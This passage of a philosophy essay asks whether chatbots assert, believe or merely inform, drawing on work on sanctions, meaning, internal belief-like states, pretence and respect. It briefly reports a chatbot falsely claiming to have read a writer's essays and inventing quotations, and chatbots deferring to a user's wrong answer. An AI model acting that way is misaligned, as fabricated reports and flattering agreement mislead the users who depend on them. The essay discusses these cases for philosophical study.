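Annie, who lied to Barney, meets all three conditions, because Barney remembers the lie, she notices that he no longer believes her, and she is worse off for it. Butlin and Viebahn accept that chatbots meet the first condition, since users can keep track of how often a chatbot is right. They think some chatbots may also meet the second, because people's judgements shape a model during human feedback training, but they think today's chatbots don't meet the third.

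To show why the third condition matters, they imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It meets the first two conditions, since people's judgements of its reliability affect what it does. But it would be odd to say that the people pressing the button had punished it, or that its next reading was an assertion.

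The rewards and penalties developers speak of are only numbers, and their effect depends on how they compare, though the words might make training seem more like punishment than recalibration does. In the training method that subtracts a group's average reward, suppose one of eight answers gets 1 and the other seven get 0. If the developers gave 11 and 10 instead, the average would also rise by 10, and the weights would change in exactly the same way. A wrong answer would be discouraged just as much with 10 points as with none. An employee may feel punished by a smaller bonus than her colleagues got, but only because she wants the money. To call the adjustment a sanction, we would first have to show that the model wants something.

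Butlin and Viebahn don't fully explain what it takes to have interests. They suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious, or to care about something in itself or its surroundings, and they see little reason to think that current chatbots meet either condition.

Caring is hard to identify from behaviour. Suppose a program books hotel rooms by email and changes its plans whenever something gets in the way. If it lies to a hotel, the hotel stops replying and the program can't book the room. That is bad for the program if it cares about booking the room, but otherwise it is bad only for its user. Changing its plans doesn't show that it cares, because a satellite navigation device also finds a new route when a road is closed, and few people would say that the device cares about arriving.

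The third condition may seem too strict even for people, but almost everyone who tells people things has some use for being believed. A man with an hour to live may not mind what anyone thinks of him tomorrow, yet he can still assert that the money is under the stairs. He presumably wants his family to find it, and they won't look there unless they believe him.

Even if asserting requires the third condition, informing doesn't. Sanctions help keep human assertions accurate because speakers change what they say to avoid them. The thermometer's button has the same effect, although nothing bad happens to the thermometer. The button works as long as people press it when the reading is wrong, and not when they dislike the temperature.

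### Beliefs and intentions

In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams gave a different reason to deny that machines assert things. He thought our concept of assertion is tied to deciding whether to say what one believes. A liar asserts something he doesn't believe, so an asserter need not believe every statement it makes. But the liar could have told the truth, and only something with beliefs has that choice. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) describes Williams's idea as the view that assertion requires an exercise of will, which a machine lacks.

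Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that speakers' intentions help determine what words mean, and that since models have no such intentions, their outputs have no meaning. In their main example, a woman called Sita looks at a window and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks it's the animal. Everyone else can see that it's a sports bat, so they naturally take her to have said something true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most of us to judge that she said something false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to understand it differently.

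They extend the argument to words that aren't ambiguous in this way. The same marks could belong to many possible languages, so something has to determine which one they belong to. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but may be about a car in British English, and the speaker's intention determines which variety she is speaking.

Sita intends, consciously or not, to speak about the animal if a thought containing her concept of that animal explains her words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that nothing in a language model explains its words in this way. They argue that training teaches a model only which tokens tend to go together, and that the same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans. They add that the model represents "bat" by the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about.

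This last point is true only of the model's first step. A transformer begins with a fixed embedding for each token, but each later layer changes the representation based on the surrounding text. So "bat" has different representations in a sentence about caves and one about cricket. This weakens the argument that a model has nothing like Sita's two concepts, though it doesn't show that the model intends anything.

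Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If the statistics of its writing were the same as ours, a model trained on it would have the same weights. They conclude that models respond to statistical patterns and not to what people could understand by a text. But meaning affects a model through those statistics. If "safe" meant dangerous, people would write it about different drugs, and the statistics would change. One could argue in the same way that a thermometer isn't sensitive to temperature, because its reading would stay the same if the temperature changed but the mercury didn't move.

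In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Matthew Stone and Una Stojnić argue that a sentence can have its ordinary meaning without a mind producing it. They base their view on the social conventions and mechanical processes that underlie human speech, and point out that even people sometimes produce words that don't match what they have in mind.

They also think we can say what is wrong with chatbots' sentences only if we treat those sentences as meaningful. In 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It praised them, assured her it had read every word, and quoted lines she had never written. It hadn't retrieved the essays. We can call its statement "I am actually reading them" false only if those words mean what they normally mean.

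Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still call the output false, given the meaning readers assign to it. In their view, we pretend that a competent English speaker produced the output, and so give it what they call ersatz meaning. This accounts for most of what we say about chatbots' mistakes, but it seems a roundabout way to explain why Guinzburg was right to complain.

Their conclusion counts more strongly against the claim that chatbots assert than against the claim that their outputs have the function of informing. They accept that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, by giving chatbots' outputs ersatz meanings. If this helps explain why chatbots persist, then the outputs can have the function of informing whether or not they have meanings of their own. The height of a column of mercury, for example, informs people of the temperature without being a sentence in any language.

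### Evidence of belief-like states

Whether models have beliefs is partly an empirical question. Williams and Bayne cite work by Marks and Tegmark (2024), who found patterns of internal activity in two Llama models that tracked whether statements were true. Shifting the activity along these patterns made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. This is better evidence than a probe alone, because it shows that the patterns affect what the models do.

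In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) studied a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a 27-billion-parameter Google model as they reasoned their way to an answer. In one test, the prompt suggested a wrong answer to a question that the model could otherwise answer correctly. For example, the prompt might contain the claim that George Auriol worked in London, followed by a question about where he worked. The correct answer was Paris.

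To measure how strongly each answer was present inside the model, the researchers copied its internal state at one layer and one step of its reasoning into a separate run of the same model. The copied state replaced a word in a sentence that began "Sure, I'll tell you about". If the model then wrote about Paris, they counted the state as containing Paris. They repeated this for every layer and step, and defined an answer's belief dominance as the share of states that contained it. If 30% of the states contained Paris and 20% contained London, Paris would lead by ten percentage points.

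The lead changed with the prompt. Some prompts attributed the wrong answer to an encyclopedia or to an anonymous Reddit post, and others told the model whether to trust the user or its own knowledge. The lead also predicted the final answer. Strengthening one of the competing answers inside the model changed the final answer in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the test. After seeing examples, the models could often predict their own dominance scores better than chance.

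These results show that something inside the models responds to evidence and instructions and then influences what they say. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues call it belief because they define beliefs by how they guide behaviour, not by whether the model holds anything to be true. But it may not be belief in the ordinary sense. In one prompt, they told the model to treat the user's claims as absolutely authoritative. A person who agreed to play along with the claim that Auriol worked in London might think a lot about London and answer "London" without believing it. A measure of which answer is most active in a model can't easily distinguish believing an answer from preparing to give it.

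Bernard Williams's requirement depends on this distinction, because a speaker must be able to believe one thing and say another. The chatbots that could name a poem's author, but went along with a user who named the wrong one, come closest to meeting it. But it is hard to tell whether such a chatbot retains the right name while saying the wrong one, or the user's mistake replaces the right name for the rest of the conversation. Only in the first case could we begin to describe the chatbot as deciding not to say what it believes.

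There is less evidence about intentions. Williams and Bayne describe a 2023 study by Todd and colleagues, who found compact internal states that seem to represent tasks, such as translating a text into Spanish or naming a country's capital. The researchers could start a task by adding its state and stop it by disrupting that state. Williams and Bayne suggest that these states may guide action somewhat as intentions do. But Grice's theory requires a speaker to intend that someone come to believe something, which is very different from having a state that makes a model translate.

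### Does informing need sincerity?

A model without beliefs can't be sincere or lie, but it could still inform people, because informing depends on accuracy, not sincerity. Honeybees, for example, inform one another about food, though we don't think of them as sincere.

Something like sincerity could still make a model more accurate. Suppose a model's internal states correctly indicate whether a drug is safe 90% of the time, but its answers match those states only 80% of the time. If mismatches are equally likely whether the state is right or wrong, the answer will be correct with probability:

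0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

If the answers always matched the states, they would be correct 90% of the time. But if the states were right only half the time, the answers would be right half the time no matter how closely they matched the states. So a match between what a model represents and what it says is valuable only to the extent that its representations are accurate.

A person's sincerity also gives us a reason to believe what they say. We often can't check what a doctor tells us, but we can reasonably believe her if we have good evidence that she is honest and knows her subject. To tell whether a chatbot's answer is sincere, researchers would first have to find the internal state that the answer is supposed to match.

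### Toddlers and proto-assertion

Cappelen and Dever think we should change our theories of assertion rather than exclude machines. They predict that we will find existing theories too closely modelled on people, and that a more abstract notion of assertion will fit AI systems. Williams and Bayne reply that someone would have to produce this new theory and show it is better than the old ones. They doubt that the best theory will count today's chatbots as full asserters.

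Williams and Bayne also think it would be a mistake to dismiss the idea that chatbots make assertions. Unlike thermometers, which are only informative, chatbots seem to do different things with sentences, such as asking questions, giving warnings and telling stories. We complain about a falsehood when a chatbot presents it as fact, but not when we have asked for fiction. Chatbots also defend their statements when challenged, give reasons for them and withdraw them when shown to be wrong, though they do so imperfectly.

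Williams and Bayne's solution is to treat assertion as something a speaker can do partially. When a parent asks, "What did you do today?", a toddler may answer, "Zoo!" This looks a lot like an older sister saying that she went to the zoo. But the toddler may have only a vague idea of what the word means and little understanding of what other people believe. They call such a child a proto-asserter, much as a child who manages a few unsteady steps is a proto-walker.

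Toddlers also cast doubt on the requirement that an asserter have something to lose. Williams and Bayne point out that losing credibility isn't bad for a toddler in any robust sense. A boy who calls a rhinoceros a dinosaur won't lose his friends over it, but he can learn when an adult corrects him. If he is at least partly asserting, then failing this third condition doesn't entirely exclude a speaker from the practice of asserting.

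Chatbots resemble toddlers only in some ways. A chatbot may grasp many concepts more firmly than a small child, and its behaviour fits the norms of assertion more closely. But the child certainly has feelings and interests, even if his credibility isn't yet one of those interests. Williams and Bayne don't say which is closer to full assertion.

Mitchell Green and Jan Michel reject partial speech acts. They hold that one either asserts or doesn't, and that the same is true of promising and betting. This is plausible for betting, where someone has to know whether to pay, but less so for assertion, because a child's ability to assert surely develops gradually.

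The recalibrating thermometer meets two of the three conditions on being open to sanction. If that were enough to make it a proto-asserter too, the category would hardly mean anything. Williams and Bayne answer that it lacks nearly everything else, since it can't defend its readings, switch from stating to asking, or understand what it displays. They think that if engineers added these abilities one by one, we would become less sure that it wasn't a proto-asserter.

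That seems right to me, but this kind of scale doesn't answer yes-or-no questions. If a chatbot half-asserts that a drug is safe, the woman who drinks alcohol while taking it still wants to know whether anyone gave her their word. The scale also combines abilities that a chatbot can have separately. Responding to correction helps keep its answers true, but being able to switch from stating to storytelling doesn't.

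### Make-believe

Mallory thinks chatbots don't assert anything and that we only pretend they do. Children can use a doll as a prop, imagining that it is a baby while knowing that it isn't. On this view, a chatbot's text is also a prop, which we use to imagine that a character is speaking to us. The text can serve as a prop even if nobody meant anything by it.

The main argument for this view is that it explains how people behave without calling them deluded. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's remarks into questions. His secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, started talking to it and soon asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of delusion. Mallory replies that if she had really believed the program was a person, she might have worried about switching it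 off at night. More likely, she was absorbed in a kind of play and wanted privacy, much as someone might not want a colleague to see them crying at a film.

Pretence can also teach us about the real world. If someone tells you that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, you imagine Italy as a boot and learn where Crotone is. Mallory thinks we use pocket calculators in a similar way. We treat the marks on the screen as answers to our questions, though the calculator understands neither. We gain knowledge because the marks reliably correspond to the right sums. We can pretend in the same way with a Ouija board, but its messages teach us nothing about the world because nothing makes them reliable.

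On this account, chatbots' outputs can still have the function of informing. People keep making calculators because their answers are right, whether or not people pretend that a calculator is answering. Chatbots' outputs could persist for the same reason.

Williams and Bayne object that Mallory's account understates the difference between a chatbot and a calculator. Mallory allows that a chatbot makes the pretence more convincing, but denies that it is closer to speaking in any deeper sense. Yet a chatbot can explain and correct its answers, and there is at least some evidence that it has belief-like states. These differences seem to go beyond how well each machine helps us pretend.

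It is also doubtful that everyone who uses a chatbot is pretending. Mallory accepts that some people believe they are talking to someone. Many others may never have thought about it. Someone in a hurry may ask a chatbot for a train time much as they would look up a street on a map, without imagining that anyone is talking to them.

### Speaking for a company

Perhaps the company behind a chatbot makes the assertions. In an example from the philosopher Philip Nickel, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She asks for the flour, but he is responsible for the request. A chatbot might similarly speak for a company, which has beliefs in whatever sense companies do and certainly has something to lose. This proposal would answer most of the objections, because the chatbot would need neither beliefs nor interests.

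It is hard to say whose assertion a chatbot's answer is. The father wanted the flour his daughter asked for. But when a chatbot tells the woman that her painkiller is safe with alcohol, probably nobody at the company has considered the question or approved the answer. A company that warns users to check its chatbot's answers also seems to be declining to vouch for each one.

Green and Michel describe a case that fits better, in which a police department uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and implicitly endorses whatever it issues. A railway that promised to honour any fare its chatbot quoted would be in a similar position. But as Williams and Bayne point out, this covers only systems that somebody has adopted as a spokesman, not the general-purpose chatbots most people use.

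Butlin and Viebahn have a further objection even to the better cases. Some proxies only read out a script, and then the assertion belongs entirely to the person who wrote it. Others, such as a press officer answering unexpected questions, have to work out what to say. She makes her own assertions about what her employer thinks, and people can blame her if she gets it wrong. A chatbot composes its answers, so it isn't much like someone reading a script. But if it is like the press officer, it needs everything an asserter needs, so appealing to the company doesn't help.

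In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr also doubts that proxies solve the problem. Löhr imagines a household assistant that tells a user in Amsterdam that a film starts at eight, which is the time in Hong Kong. The assistant apologises and promises to be more careful. When a friend tells you something, she owes it to you in particular that it is true, and Löhr thinks we can't make sense of such conversations without treating the assistant as owing us the same. Yet the assistant doesn't seem able to bear responsibility, and nobody else made the statement. Löhr concludes that either chatbots don't really speak or we should broaden our notion of responsibility, and prefers the second option.

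But the company can be responsible for the harm without having made the statement. If a faulty thermometer leads a parent to ignore a fever, the parent can blame the manufacturer without supposing that the manufacturer asserted that the child was well. Penalties on developers for false answers don't need a theory of proxy assertion either. Löhr's more personal kind of debt, in which someone who gave you their word owes you an apology, would still be missing.

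### Respect

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that this personal relation is essential to assertion. The argument uses "assertion" in a narrow sense, for the kind of statement that is supposed to pass on knowledge directly by giving one's word. It has six steps:

1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect for the other person.
2. Present-day language models are incapable of discursive respect.
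3. So they are incapable of cooperative speech.
4. To assert something, one must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that the most successful assertions do.
5. That requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
6. So present-day language models can't assert anything.

Discursive respect is a disposition to take proper account of what the other person wants from the conversation, and to act accordingly. If a lost traveller wants to find platform four, a speaker with discursive respect tries to give her true, relevant and clear directions.

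The second step needs the most defence, because a chatbot that answers your question might seem to be taking account of what you want. Almotahari argues that respect in a joint activity requires respect in return. If you make an effort on my behalf and I make none on yours, I am taking advantage of you. If I walked away while you were mid-sentence, I would owe you an explanation or an apology. But I owe a chatbot nothing when I close the window halfway through its answer, so it can't have had the kind of respect for me that I would have to return.

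Some people feel they should be polite to chatbots. Almotahari compares them to players who dislike hurting animals in video games even though they know the animals aren't real. We owe people respect partly because disrespect can harm them by making them feel small. Almotahari thinks nothing we say to a present-day model can harm it in this way.

The example of closing the window is persuasive about what we owe chatbots, but less so about what they are disposed to do. It may show only that a model has no feelings to hurt. A model could still be disposed to work out what a user wants to know and tell her the truth about it, and this seems to be the part of respect that helps her learn. Almotahari would answer that such a disposition isn't respect, since real respect puts the other person under an obligation. But then the obligation depends on something that doesn't affect whether the answer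 is true.

Almotahari also allows exceptions. An adult talking to a very young child may show respect without being owed any in return, because the adult has to put in most of the effort. A chatbot that knows far more than its user might be putting in most of the effort too, and then the fact that nobody owes it respect would be weak evidence that it shows none. Almotahari could reply that talk with small children isn't fully cooperative, so chatbots still wouldn't be asserting in the narrow sense.

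The fifth step is easier to accept. If you learned that someone who gave you directions didn't care where you ended up, you would have less reason to trust them. You might still trust them if you had other evidence that their directions were reliable, but you would then be treating them more like a signpost than like someone who had given you their word.

Almotahari accepts that a reliable chatbot could pass on knowledge this way, and compares it to the signals of macaques. Such signals can have the function of informing, as the honeybee's dance does, even though macaques don't vouch for what they signal. The woman with the painkiller could learn from a chatbot in the same way, but she would need evidence that its answers about medicines are usually right, because she couldn't count on it to care what happens to her.
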